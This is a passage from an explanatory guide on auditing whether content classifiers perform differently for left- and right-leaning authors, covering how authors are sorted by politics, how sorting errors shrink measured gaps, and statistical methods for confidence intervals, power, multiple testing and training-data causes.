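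These scores are good for models with no training on the task. But everyone in the study had either declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum, and none were centrists. Older methods also worked best on people like these.

*Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader group of 1,384 X users, mostly outside the United States, who had described their politics in a 2018 survey. GPT-4o and o3, both OpenAI models, received the usernames and could look up the accounts online. They inferred political orientation less accurately than age, gender or social class, and o3's accuracy did not exceed 50% when it had three options. GPT-4o was significantly less accurate for conservatives than for liberals or moderates.

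The study counted people as liberal or conservative only if they had chosen "strongly" in the survey, so the conservatives GPT-4o had trouble classifying were not borderline cases. But some of them may have changed their views in the seven years since. These studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, although no model can reliably identify the politics of someone whose posts give no sign of them.

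### What mis-sorting does to a measured gap

Suppose an audit has equal numbers of posts by left-leaning and right-leaning authors. The classifier's true accuracy is A_L for the left and A_R for the right, and a share e of each side's posts ends up in the wrong group. Suppose also that the classifier is as accurate on the mis-sorted posts as on other posts by the same side. The group marked "left" is then a mixture of the two sides, and so is the group marked "right":

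measured accuracy on the left = (1 − e) × A_L + e × A_R

measured accuracy on the right = (1 − e) × A_R + e × A_L

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

If the sorting method gets 15% of posts wrong, a true gap of 10 points appears as 7. Each mis-sorted post counts twice because it is missing from one group and present in the other. Here is what happens to a 10-point gap at other levels of accuracy, including those that Cohen and Ruths found for political figures and modest users:

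| Share sorted correctly | e | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 9.0 points |
| 91% | 9% | 8.2 points |
| 85% | 15% | 7.0 points |
| 68% | 32% | 3.6 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

An audit that sorted ordinary users by their text could therefore miss most of a large gap. A small measured gap is weak evidence of equal performance unless the auditor knows how accurate the sorting was. An auditor who knows the sorting error rate e can divide the measured gap by (1 − 2e) to estimate the true one, but the margin of error grows by the same factor.

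If the groups are unequal in size, let a be the share of posts marked "left" that are really from the right, and b the share of posts marked "right" that are really from the left. The measured gap is then (1 − a − b) times the true gap. Suppose there are 7,500 posts from the left and 2,500 from the right, and 15% of each are mis-sorted. The group marked "right" has 3,250 posts, of which 1,125 are from the left, so b is about 35%, while a is about 6%. A true gap of 10 points would be measured as about 6. For a gap in false positive rates, a and b have to be calculated from harmless posts only, since the rate covers only those posts.

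All of this assumes that sorting errors are unrelated to classification errors, which is doubtful when both come from the same text. For example, a hate speech classifier might be 90% accurate on posts written in a typically left-wing style and 70% accurate on posts in a typically right-wing style, whoever wrote them. If 15% of authors on each side write in the other side's style, a language model that sorts authors by style will get exactly those people wrong. True accuracy is then 87% for the left and 73% for the right, a gap of 14 points. The audit would compare the two styles and report a gap of 20 points, whereas the formula predicts 9.8.

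The assumption also fails if the method sorts users by the same thing the classifier is supposed to detect. *F\*\*\* You Biden* (Singh, Mondal and Menczer, 2026) examined toxic replies on X during the 2024 US election. The study used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to infer each replier's party from the reply, the original post and the replier's profile. Measured against human coders' labels, the model's F1 scores were 0.89 for Democrats and 0.93 for Republicans, but only 0.62 for replies marked "unsure".

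The model's instructions listed anger at Republicans as a sign of a Democrat and anger at Democrats as a sign of a Republican. The model might therefore label a Republican who insulted Trump as a Democrat, but would be less likely to mislabel one who disagreed with him politely. These errors could have contributed to the study's finding that replies to the other party were more toxic than replies within a party. They would also be a serious problem in an audit of a toxicity classifier that used the same labels, because the pattern of labeling errors would be different for the most hostile posts.

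Sorting users by the accounts they follow reduces this problem because it doesn't use their posts. But someone who follows mostly opposing politicians to attack them will still be put in the wrong group, and will probably also write unusually hostile posts.

### People outside a left-right split

Many people don't fit into either group. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) describes most voters as moderates, but Fulay and Roy dropped users with intermediate scores, and Lee and colleagues had no category for moderates. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues included moderates in their survey but excluded 399 people, about a tenth of the sample, who described their politics as "apathetic" or "other".

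Non-voters are missing for different reasons. Those who never registered are absent from voter files, and those with little interest in politics are unlikely to follow ten politicians or join a partisan forum. Non-voters can still have opinions, and their posts can still be removed by mistake.

Leaving out users sorted as neither left nor right can hide poor performance. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate for left-leaning users and for right-leaning users, but 80% accurate for everyone else, who write half of all posts. The gap between left and right is zero, but the error rate is twice as high for the unsorted users. Reporting them as a third group would reveal this.

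A single left-right scale simplifies even firm political views. Volf and Simko (2025), in *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, note that political scientists also use scales with several dimensions, which could place someone on the left on economic policy and on the right on another issue. They add that one text can support both sides.

Countries with several large parties need more than two groups. Baran, Kajstura and colleagues (2022), in *Does Twitter know your political views?*, sorted Polish users among five parties by counting their likes on posts by each party's politicians, with a minimum of ten likes. In a test on 133 users, the method matched the judgement of human annotators with 95% accuracy. The researchers then trained a language model to infer the party from single tweets. The model correctly identified 75% of tweets by supporters of Law and Justice,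 the largest party, but only 7% of those by supporters of the centrist Poland 2050, which was third in the polls at 14%. The researchers attribute this mainly to the small number of Poland 2050 supporters in the data and to opinions that were hard to tell apart from those of other parties.

With five parties there are ten possible accuracy gaps between pairs, and putting users in the wrong party shrinks some of the measured gaps more than others. The Polish model mostly confused parties with similar views, so an audit that relied on it would be more likely to miss a gap between two such parties than one between parties at opposite ends of the spectrum.

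## How to calculate and report the gap

After sorting authors into left and right, an auditor can calculate the accuracy gap by subtracting one group's accuracy from the other's. Working out how precise that result is and what could explain it takes more work. Fulay and Roy's classifier of hostility between parties is a useful example because the study's supplementary tables give detailed results by author group. The classifier was 82% accurate for left-leaning authors and 80% accurate for right-leaning ones, which Fulay and Roy describe as "slightly better" for the left. Their 4,399 labelled posts are too few to confirm or rule out a gap of that size.

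### Drawing the sample

Fulay and Roy divided their collection into strata by the author's leaning, the leaning of the politician or party mentioned, the type of user and the year. One stratum, for example, was tweets about the left by right-leaning politicians in 2019. They drew a set number of posts from each stratum, where the data allowed, for the annotators to label.

A stratified sample is a sensible design for comparing groups. Politicians wrote only 0.3% of the political tweets in the collection, so a simple random sample of 4,399 tweets would have included about 13 of theirs, while the stratified sample included 1,120.

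However, the overall accuracy of 81% describes the sample, not the whole collection. To estimate accuracy on the collection, an auditor would weight each stratum's result by its share of all posts. Estimating accuracy for each author group requires the same weighting, using shares of that group's posts. The classifier was less accurate on politicians' posts (77%) than on those of journalists and other users (83% combined). If politicians had written 30% of the right-leaning posts in the sample and 20% of the left-leaning ones, that alone would have produced a gap of about 0.6 points. The published tables show leaning and user type separately, so readers can't check whether this happened.

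### Scoring every post

With so few labelled posts, Fulay and Roy used five-fold cross-validation, which lets every post serve for both training and testing:

1. Divide the posts into five parts of about 880 each.
2. Train the model on four parts and use it to label the fifth.
3. Repeat until each part has been the test part once.
4. Compare all the predictions with the reference labels, then calculate the scores for each author group.

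The scores therefore come from five slightly different models, each of which labelled only posts it had not trained on. Information about the test posts can still leak in, in two ways. First, training took three passes through the posts, and Fulay and Roy saved the version with the lowest error on evaluation data. If that data was the same fifth used for the final scores, the scores will be slightly too high. An auditor can avoid this by setting aside part of the training data for choosing the version.

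The other leak occurs when one author's posts end up in both the training and test parts, so the model may be tested on a person whose habits it has already learned. Keeping all of an author's posts in the same part prevents this. An auditor shouldn't assume that either leak affects both author groups equally and leaves the gap unchanged.

### How uncertain a two-point gap is

A different sample of posts would have given slightly different accuracies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out standard formulas for this uncertainty, which apply to any test scored as right or wrong. If accuracy is p on n posts, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). To get the standard error of a gap between two separate groups, square each group's standard error, add the squares and take the root:

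standard error of the gap = √(0.82 × 0.18 / 2,052 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 2,347) = 0.0118, or about 1.2 points

Dividing the gap by its standard error gives z = 2 / 1.18 = 1.7. If the classifier were equally accurate for both groups, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 9% of the time. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if that probability is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96, so this gap is not significant. The 95% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly −0.3 to 4.3 points.

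The classifier could therefore be equally accurate for both groups, or four points less accurate for right-leaning authors. "Slightly better" is true of these 4,399 posts but may not be true of the other 97 million.

Rounding adds to the uncertainty. A published 0.82 could be from 0.815 to 0.825, and 0.80 from 0.795 to 0.805, so the gap in the sample itself could be between 1 and 3 points. The tables also give recall for each category, from which accuracy can be recalculated, and the two sets of figures agree only if the gap is between about 1.1 and 2.5 points. Across that range, z goes from 0.9 to 2.1, and the upper value would be statistically significant. Reporting the figures to three decimal places would have removed nearly all of this uncertainty.

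### Several posts by one author

The formula assumes that posts are independent, but posts by the same person tend to resemble each other. If the classifier misclassifies one person's sarcastic post, it will probably make the same mistake on others by that person. In an extreme example from elsewhere in Fulay and Roy's data, right-leaning influencers seemed unusually hostile, largely because one of them kept posting very similar attacks on the same left-leaning politician. Without that account, there was no significant difference between the parties.

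The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between results within a cluster (here, one author's posts). If the classifier always gets an author's posts all right or all wrong, they count as a single observation, and if its results on them are uncorrelated, the standard error does not change. When each author writes m posts and the correlation between results for the same author is r, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)r).

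Fulay and Roy's tables give the number of posts but not the number of authors, so readers can't apply the correction. With five posts per author and a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would rise from 1.2 points to 1.6, and the interval would become −1.1 to 5.1. The actual increase may well be smaller, since most ordinary users probably appeared only once in the sample. But on a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Free software, such as the Python library described in *evalci* (2026), can do the calculation.

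### How many posts are enough

An auditor can work out before labelling anything how large a test set must be. The calculation depends on statistical power, which is the chance of getting a significant result if there really is a gap of a given size. For 80% power, the number of posts needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_L(1 − p_L) + p_R(1 − p_R)] / gap²

where p_L and p_R are the expected accuracies for the left and the right. When both are close to 81%, this gives:

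| True gap | Posts needed per group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 970 |
| 3 points | 2,700 |
| 2 points | 6,000 |
| 1 point | 24,200 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many posts. Fulay and Roy had between 2,000 and 2,400 posts per group, so if the true gap is two percentage points, they had about a 39% chance of finding a significant difference. The smallest gap they had an 80% chance of detecting was 3.3 points. The lack of a significant gap is therefore weak evidence of equal accuracy. This is not a criticism of the study, which was meant to measure hostility rather than audit the classifier.

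Sorting authors into the wrong political group further increases the number of posts needed. If 15% of each side's posts are in the wrong group, a true gap of two points will measure as 1.4, and an auditor needs about 12,300 posts per group to detect it.

### Separating category mix from performance

Accuracy depends partly on what each group posts. Neutral posts were the easiest for Fulay and Roy's classifier, and left-leaning authors had slightly more of them in the sample:

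| Category | Share of left's posts | Share of right's posts | Recall, left | Recall, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 18.4% | 20.8% | 62% | 63% |
| Neutral | 76.4% | 74.5% | 88% | 87% |
| Positive | 5.3% | 4.7% | 67% | 55% |

A group's accuracy is the average of its recalls, weighted by the share of its posts in each category. This comes to 82.1% for the left and 80.5% for the right, so the gap is 1.6 points before rounding to whole percentages.

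Standardisation shows how much of the gap comes from the mix of categories. Take the recalls for right-leaning authors and apply them to the left's mix:

0.184 × 63% + 0.764 × 87% + 0.053 × 55% = 80.9%

If right-leaning authors had written the same mix of negative, neutral and positive posts as left-leaning authors, accuracy on their posts would have been 80.9% instead of 80.5%. The mix therefore explains about 0.4 points of the gap, and differences in recall explain the other 1.2. The recall differences add 0.8 points on neutral posts and 0.6 on positive posts, and subtract 0.2 on negative posts. Using the left's recalls and the right's mix instead attributes 0.5 points to the mix. Neither answer is more correct, so a report should state which mix it used.

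The remaining 1.2 points are not proof that the classifier is worse for the right. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model usually performs differently for different groups when their data differ. Standardising by category removes the whole gap only if each category looks the same in both groups and the model doesn't use group membership. Some of the gap would remain if, for instance, right-leaning authors praised politicians more ironically.

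A bad classifier can also pass this test. A classifier that assigned labels at random would have the same recall for both sides, so its entire accuracy gap would disappear after standardisation and be attributed to the mix of labels. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting standardised results alongside the ordinary ones and using knowledge of how the data arose to choose what to control for.

### Checking each kind of error

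For a study of hostility, an important mistake is marking a post negative when it isn't. Fulay and Roy don't list the rate of this mistake, called the false positive rate, but readers can calculate it from their tables. Among right-leaning authors, 489 posts were negative and the model found 63% of them, or 308. Its precision was 62%, so it must have marked about 497 posts negative, 189 of them wrongly. Dividing 189 by the 1,858 posts that were neutral or positive gives a false positive rate of 10.2%. For left-leaning authors, the same steps give 137 out of 1,675, or 8.2%.

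The gap is two points, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 3.9, so it is just statistically significant. The classifier was about a quarter more likely to wrongly label text as hostile if its author leaned right. This is more worrying than the accuracy gap, but the result is fragile. Because of rounding, the gap in the sample could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 points, and an auditor who checks enough measures will eventually find one that passes the significance threshold by chance.

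The standard error for this rate has to use the 1,675 and 1,858 posts that could have produced a false positive, not all the posts in each group. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026), an audit of a content moderation system, follows the same rule and warns that using a group's full count overstates the effective sample size.

The rule matters most for rare categories. The largest difference in the tables is in recall for positive posts, which was 67% for left-leaning authors and 55% for right-leaning ones. But the two groups had only 108 and 110 positive posts, so the standard error of the difference is 6.6 points and the interval runs from about −1 to 25 points. The classifier might be equally good at recognising praise from both sides, or far worse at recognising praise from the right. Detecting a 12-point gap reliably would take about 255 positive posts per group. Since only 5% of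 the posts were positive, an auditor would have to label around 5,000 posts from each side to find that many.

Those few posts also have a large effect on macro F1, which was 0.71 for left-leaning authors and 0.68 for right-leaning ones. Because macro F1 counts all three categories equally, about four-fifths of the gap comes from the 218 positive posts, which are 5% of the test set. Macro F1 has no simple formula for its standard error, so the usual method is the bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples of authors from the original sample, with replacement, and recalculates the gap for each. The middle 95% of these gaps is the 95% confidence interval.

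### When higher accuracy means worse performance

Accuracy can even put groups in the wrong order. Fulay and Roy also broke down 3,410 of the posts by type of user:

| Type of user | Posts | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "neutral" | Macro F1 | Recall for negative posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 658 | 87% | 88% | 0.64 | 57% |
| Politicians | 1,120 | 77% | 65% | 0.72 | 67% |
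| Politically active users | 1,632 | 81% | 74% | 0.66 | 66% |

The classifier was most accurate on journalists' posts, but 579 of those 658 posts were neutral, so a program that labeled every post neutral would have done slightly better. On politicians' posts, the classifier beat the same program by 12 points. It also found more of the politicians' negative posts than of the journalists'. When it marked a post negative, it was right 70% of the time for politicians and 49% of the time for journalists. Fulay and Roy therefore describe the classifier as better on politicians and active users than on journalists.

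The same thing could happen between left and right if one side posted much more neutral material than the other. In this sample, always answering "neutral" would score 76% on the left and 74% on the right, so the accuracy gap is not badly distorted. Reporting that baseline next to each group's accuracy lets readers check for this distortion.

### Accounting for other differences

Groups can differ in many ways besides politics. Barocas and colleagues mention a US government test of face recognition in which the error rate was higher for images of Asian people, possibly because more time had passed between the photographs being compared. In a political audit, the groups may similarly differ in year, platform, topic or type of user.

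Barocas and colleagues describe three ways of dealing with such factors. An auditor can use data that reflect the real population, which measures the gap people actually experience but leaves its cause unclear. The auditor can also hold factors constant, for example by testing only 2020 tweets by ordinary users. That makes the comparison cleaner but could miss a gap that exists only among politicians. The most informative method is to include a range of values for each factor and report every combination, but this requires far more data.

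As a practical compromise, a regression can use the author's leaning, the user type, the year and the target to predict whether the classifier labelled each post correctly. A mixed-effects regression also adjusts for each author, to account for several posts by the same person. The coefficient on leaning then estimates the gap between otherwise similar posts. Barocas and colleagues recommend this kind of model for grouped data, but warn that it relies on strong assumptions about how the data are distributed. The model also can't separate two factors that always occur together.

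### Testing several gaps at once

Fulay and Roy compared two author groups, two targets, three periods and three types of user, which makes eight pairs within those categories. Even with no real differences, eight independent tests at the 5% level would have a 34% chance of producing at least one significant result. Testing several measures for each pair would raise that chance further.

To illustrate two common corrections, this table lists the eight accuracy gaps in order of p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the classifier were equally accurate for the groups. The p-values are calculated from the rounded accuracies.

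| Comparison | Gap in points | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists and politicians | 10 | under 0.0001 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| Journalists and active users | 6 | 0.0002 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| Active users and politicians | 4 | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| 2011–15 and 2021–23 | 4 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 2011–15 and 2016–20 | 3 | 0.029 | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| Left-leaning and right-leaning authors | 2 | 0.091 | 0.017 | 0.038 |
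| 2016–20 and 2021–23 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.044 |
| Posts about the left and about the right | 0 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The Holm method starts at the top row and stops at the first p-value above its limit, so only the first two gaps pass. The method keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, and *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* uses it for every pair of groups. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) uses the simpler and stricter Bonferroni correction, which applies the first row's limit to every test.

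The Benjamini-Hochberg method accepts every gap down to the last row whose p-value is within its limit, here the first five gaps. It allows some false alarms but is designed to keep them to 5% of accepted gaps, on average. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) recommends it for flagging groups when there are many to check. It is suited to finding problems to investigate, while Holm is the better choice for a public claim that a particular gap is real.

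The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning authors fails both tests, even without a correction. An auditor who had chosen in advance to test only that gap would not need to correct for the others. Barocas and colleagues call this a confirmatory evaluation, while an exploratory one looks for patterns and leaves confirming them to a later study. They consider most well-known evaluations of performance by group exploratory. Fulay and Roy's breakdown is also exploratory, as is the false positive gap calculated from it, which would need a new set of posts to confirm.

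Testing for a gap of exactly zero isn't always useful, because a large enough sample will make even a trivial gap statistically significant. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests instead whether a group's result differs by more than a stated tolerance. Fulay and Roy's data would support a firm conclusion that the accuracy gap is within a tolerance of five points, because the whole interval for the gap lies inside that range, but would be inconclusive with a tolerance of two points. The auditor should choose the tolerance before seeing the results.

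### Groups that are too small

Some groups will have very few posts even in a carefully drawn sample. Only 11 of the journalists' posts were positive, and the classifier found six of them. The ordinary formula for a confidence interval is unreliable with such small numbers. Wilson's interval, which *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses, is more reliable and gives a range of 28% to 79% for the share of positive posts the classifier finds.

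Analysts can leave small groups out. *meval* (2025) describes a toolbox that lets users set a minimum group size. Analysts can also merge small groups into a larger category such as "other", but this can hide a problem if the merged groups have little in common.

A third option is to borrow information from the other groups. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* compares several ways of doing this on hospital data, where a test set of 5,000 patients included only six Hispanic women over 80. The simplest to explain is empirical Bayes, which moves each group's result towards the overall average:

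estimate = overall result + w × (group's result − overall result), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the group's result and τ is how much the groups' true results vary. The less data a group has, the more its result moves toward the overall figure. For example, Fulay and Roy's overall recall on positive posts is 61%. If τ is 10 points, w is about 0.3 for the journalists' 11 posts, so their recall moves from 55% to 59%. For the politicians' 150 posts, w is about 0.9, so their recall moves from 69% to 68%.

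In the hospital study, pooling methods like this one produced much more accurate estimates for small groups than separate calculations did. But they also pull the groups' estimates closer together, so they can understate a real gap. They are most useful with many groups, such as five parties on three platforms, and help little with a single comparison between left and right.

When a test finds no significant gap for a small group, the result should count as unresolved, not as evidence of fairness. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a real 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and about 95% when it had 120. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) adds that a group can be so small that no gap, however wide, would be conclusive. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits models that predict patients' health risks, therefore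 calculates the smallest detectable gap separately for each comparison. The median group in its data had 308 patients, and the smallest had 30.

### What to report

The recent statistical papers largely agree on the essentials. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* calls for reporting the raw gaps, confidence intervals, group sizes and smallest detectable gap. Miller adds the number of clusters (here, authors). Barocas and colleagues also want evaluators to document their choices, including how they assigned people to groups and which other factors they considered. They warn that if the reference labels are wrong in unknown ways, the results are meaningless, however careful the rest of the design is.

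It helps to consider the relative gap as well as the absolute one. If a classifier gets 1% of cases wrong for one group and 10% for another, the absolute gap is nine percentage points, but the second group has ten times the error rate. This is easier to see from error rates than from accuracy, because readers tend to overlook differences between numbers close to 100%.

Here is how such a report could look for Fulay and Roy's classifier. The first table describes the test:

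| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of group | Authors of the posts |
| How leaning was assigned | Mainly from accounts followed on Twitter and political forums used on Reddit; users with intermediate scores dropped |
| Posts | 4,399 from the years 2010 to 2023, all mentioning a US politician or political group |
| Sampling | Stratified by author's leaning, target, user type and year; results not reweighted |
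| Reference labels | Three annotators; agreement of 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance |
| Scoring | Five-fold cross-validation |
| Main comparison | Accuracy for left-leaning and right-leaning authors; all other rows exploratory |
| Smallest accuracy gap detectable with 80% power | 3.3 points |

The second gives the results. Gaps are left minus right, in percentage points except for macro F1. The intervals assume that posts are independent and are not adjusted for rounding or the number of measures tested.

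| Measure | Left-leaning authors | Right-leaning authors | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 2,052 | 2,347 | | |
| Distinct authors | Not given in the breakdown | Not given in the breakdown | | |
| Negative / neutral / positive posts | 377 / 1,567 / 108 | 489 / 1,748 / 110 | | |
| Accuracy of always answering "neutral" | 76% | 74% | | |
| Accuracy | 82% | 80% | 2 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
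| Accuracy with the left's mix of categories | 82.1% | 80.9% | 1.2 | −1.0 to 3.4 |
| Neutral or positive posts wrongly marked negative | 8.2% | 10.2% | −2.0 | −3.9 to −0.1 |
| Negative posts missed | 38% | 37% | 1 | −5.5 to 7.5 |
| Precision for negative posts | 63% | 62% | 1 | −5.5 to 7.5 |
| Positive posts missed | 33% | 45% | −12 | −25 to 1 |
| Macro F1 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 | Requires the individual posts |

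## Whether classifiers work better for the side their training data favoured

If an audit finds a real accuracy gap, the training data are an obvious possible cause. A hate speech classifier trained mostly on posts by left-leaning users might well do better on other left-leaning posts. Training data can favour a side in at least four ways, and these lead to different errors.

| How the data favour one side | Likely errors for the other side | When the gap should fade |
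|---|---|---|
| More examples of its posts | More errors of every kind | Both sides have plenty of examples, or they write alike |
| Labels that fit its usage | Harmless slang flagged, unfamiliar insults missed | Annotators correct the labels |
| Pretraining text that shares its views | True but unfamiliar claims flagged | Later training covers the disputed claims |
| The other side's style appears mainly in the flagged category | Harmless posts flagged | Developers add harmless posts in that style |

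Some evidence supports each of these, but most of it concerns outlets, targets or groups unrelated to politics. Very little of it compares a classifier's accuracy on posts by left-leaning and right-leaning authors.

### More examples from one side

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, divide a group's error rate into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

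Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the information it has. For example, "Great job, Senator" could be praise or sarcasm, and the words alone may not show which. The other two parts are defined by imagining many models of the same kind, each trained on a different sample of posts, and taking their majority vote on each new post. Bias is the error that comes from the vote differing from the best possible prediction. This statistical bias is unrelated to political bias. Variance is the error that comes from individual models differing from the vote. It counts as negative on posts where the vote is wrong, because a model that disagrees with a wrong vote is right.

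Extra examples mainly reduce variance. They can't remove noise or make a simple model flexible enough to fit both groups. A side with more examples should therefore have an advantage when data are scarce, and that advantage should shrink as the training set grows.

Chen and colleagues predicted people's incomes from US census data. The gap between men and women in false negative rates fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. But the fitted curves suggested that even with unlimited data, gaps of about four points in false negative rates and about eight points in false positive rates would remain. In a second test, which predicted hospital deaths, White patients made up 71% of the data, but the error was lowest for Hispanic patients, who made up 3%.

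Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, add that one group's examples can also help the other. They model the error for group g as

error ≈ σ² / n_g^p + τ² / n^q + δ

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n is the total from all groups. The first term shrinks as the group supplies more of its own examples, and the second shrinks with examples from anyone. The last term, δ, is a floor that more data of the same kind cannot lower. The other letters are constants estimated from experiments, and σ, τ and δ can differ between groups.

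An invented case shows how much depends on the floor. Suppose a classifier's error on each side's posts is the floor plus 2 / √n_g, and the left always supplies four times as many posts as the right:

| Training posts, left and right | Error on the right (floor 5%) | Error on the left (floor 5%) | Error on the left (floor 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 and 1,000 | 11.3% | 8.2% | 11.2% |
| 40,000 and 10,000 | 7.0% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
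| 400,000 and 100,000 | 5.6% | 5.3% | 8.3% |

If both sides have the same floor, the left's advantage falls from about three points to less than one. If left-leaning posts are harder to classify, perhaps because they are more ironic, the left ends up well behind despite having four times as many training examples.

Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to five datasets. For photographs of animals and vehicles, nearly all the benefit came from a group's own examples. For book reviews, grouped by genre, the total number of reviews mattered more. They warn against reading too much into the exact estimates. But the contrast makes sense, since reviews of history books and fantasy novels use many of the same words to express approval.

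They also varied each group's share of a fixed-size training set. Over a wide middle range of shares, overall error hardly changed, while each group's error could change considerably. A developer who watched only the overall score might not notice that a new mix of training posts had helped one side at the other's expense.

### Why a group's share sometimes makes no difference

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to predict when a group's share of the training data matters. They fine-tuned models that were already trained, meaning they trained them further on a specific task. For each pair of groups, they used eleven mixes, ranging from 0% to 100% of one group, with the same total number of examples. One of their four datasets consisted of toxic and harmless online comments. None of the groups they describe was political.

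The results varied widely. A model for reading chest X-rays was just as accurate on older patients when its fine-tuning data included none of them. A model for skin images was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when it was trained without any from that source. Neither a group's share of the original training data nor the model's earlier accuracy on that group reliably predicted how much the group would gain from a larger share of the fine-tuning data.

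A better predictor was how differently the model represented the two groups. Before a neural network gives its answer, it converts each text or image into a list of numbers, and similar inputs usually get similar numbers. If hateful posts from both sides get similar numbers, and so do harmless posts from both sides, what the model learns from one side should work for the other.

Alloula and colleagues prove a version of this for models in which only the last layer changes during fine-tuning. Let ε be the largest difference between the two groups in the probability that a post with a given label falls in any particular region of the number space. Changing the mix of groups can then alter a group's accuracy by at most

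2ε + the change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays the same, neither group's accuracy can change by more than two percentage points. In experiments that went beyond the conditions of the proof, groups that were further apart also tended to be more sensitive to their share of the data.

This suggests that, for political groups, balanced training data matters more for activists than for ordinary users. Cohen and Ruths found much less overlap between the parties' topics among politicians than among people who only occasionally tweeted about politics. A classifier trained on few posts by Republican activists might therefore classify them poorly but other Republicans well. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies measured how far apart a model places left-leaning and right-leaning authors.

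### Leaving one side's publishers out

The most direct political test of missing training examples is in *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024). Its dataset, misinfo-general, contains 4.2 million articles from 488 news publishers, covering 2017 to 2022. The dataset groups articles by publisher and labels each one reliable or unreliable based on its publisher's rating on the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

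The researchers trained a classifier without any articles from left-leaning publishers and tested it on those publishers. They did the same for right-leaning publishers. They scored both classifiers with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

| Publishers left out of training | Score on new articles from publishers in the training set | Score on publishers left out | Change |
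|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.49 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| Right-leaning | 0.56 | 0.19 | −0.37 |

Some of this drop would occur with any unfamiliar publisher. But the score fell by only about 0.10 when the researchers left out the publishers with the fewest articles, whatever their politics, and by considerably more when they left out a whole political side.

The larger drop for the right is harder to interpret. The two scores in each row come from different articles, and right-leaning publishers might be difficult to classify even for a model trained on them. Leaving out the right also gave the classifier fewer examples of unreliable news to learn from. The published F1 scores imply that unreliable articles made up at most about 15% of the articles from the remaining publishers, compared with at least 17% when the left was missing.

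Another complication is that each article takes its publisher's label, so a truthful article in an unreliable newspaper counts as unreliable. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to recognise publishers' habits. Verhoeven and colleagues reduced this problem by masking publishers' references to themselves and removing duplicate articles. Even so, their result is better evidence about recognising unfamiliar outlets than about detecting false claims by users.

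### Labels that fit one side's usage

A side can supply half of the training posts and still be at a disadvantage if annotators misunderstand its posts. The classifier will learn to flag a group's friendly insults if annotators take them literally, and to miss coded insults that annotators don't recognise. Adding more posts labelled in the same way would only make the classifier repeat these mistakes more consistently.

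The clearest example concerns countries. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of Perspective API with words used in India. The tool gave low toxicity scores to "presstitute", an insult that combines "press" and "prostitute", but higher scores to sentences containing "Muslim" or "Hindu", even harmless ones. It therefore both underrated and overrated toxicity in language from the same country. The scores don't establish whether the annotators misread Indian usage or saw too little of it.

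Parties have their own slang too, so the same thing could happen to them. To test this, researchers could ask people who know a party's slang to relabel a sample of posts, then retrain the classifier on the new labels. If accuracy improved for that party's users on a test set labelled with equal care, the old labels would have been part of the problem. The annotators' own politics may also affect the labels, but that is a separate problem from misunderstanding the words.

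### One side's style in the flagged category

Harmful content makes up no more than 3% of tweets, according to Garg and colleagues, so researchers who labelled random tweets would have to read a huge number of harmless ones. Many researchers instead search for keywords or topics that they expect to attract abuse. This finds more hateful posts, but it can also teach a classifier to associate the topic itself with hate.

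Suppose researchers search for far-right hate and collect 100 posts containing a right-wing slogan, of which 75 are hateful. A simple classifier trained on these posts learns to flag the slogan. If only 5% of the posts containing it on the platform are hateful, 95% of the flags will be wrong. All the training examples came from the right, yet its harmless users are worse off. Adding 900 harmless posts with the slogan to the training data would reduce the hateful share from 75% to 7.5%, and the classifier would have to rely on other clues.

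Wich, Bauer and Groh (2020), in *Impact of Politically Biased Data on Hate Speech Classification*, ran an experiment on German tweets that bears on this. They started with 5,147 offensive and 10,420 harmless tweets that people had labelled, and changed only the harmless ones:

1. They chose seven accounts on the radical left and seven on the radical right, including politicians, youth organisations and news sites.
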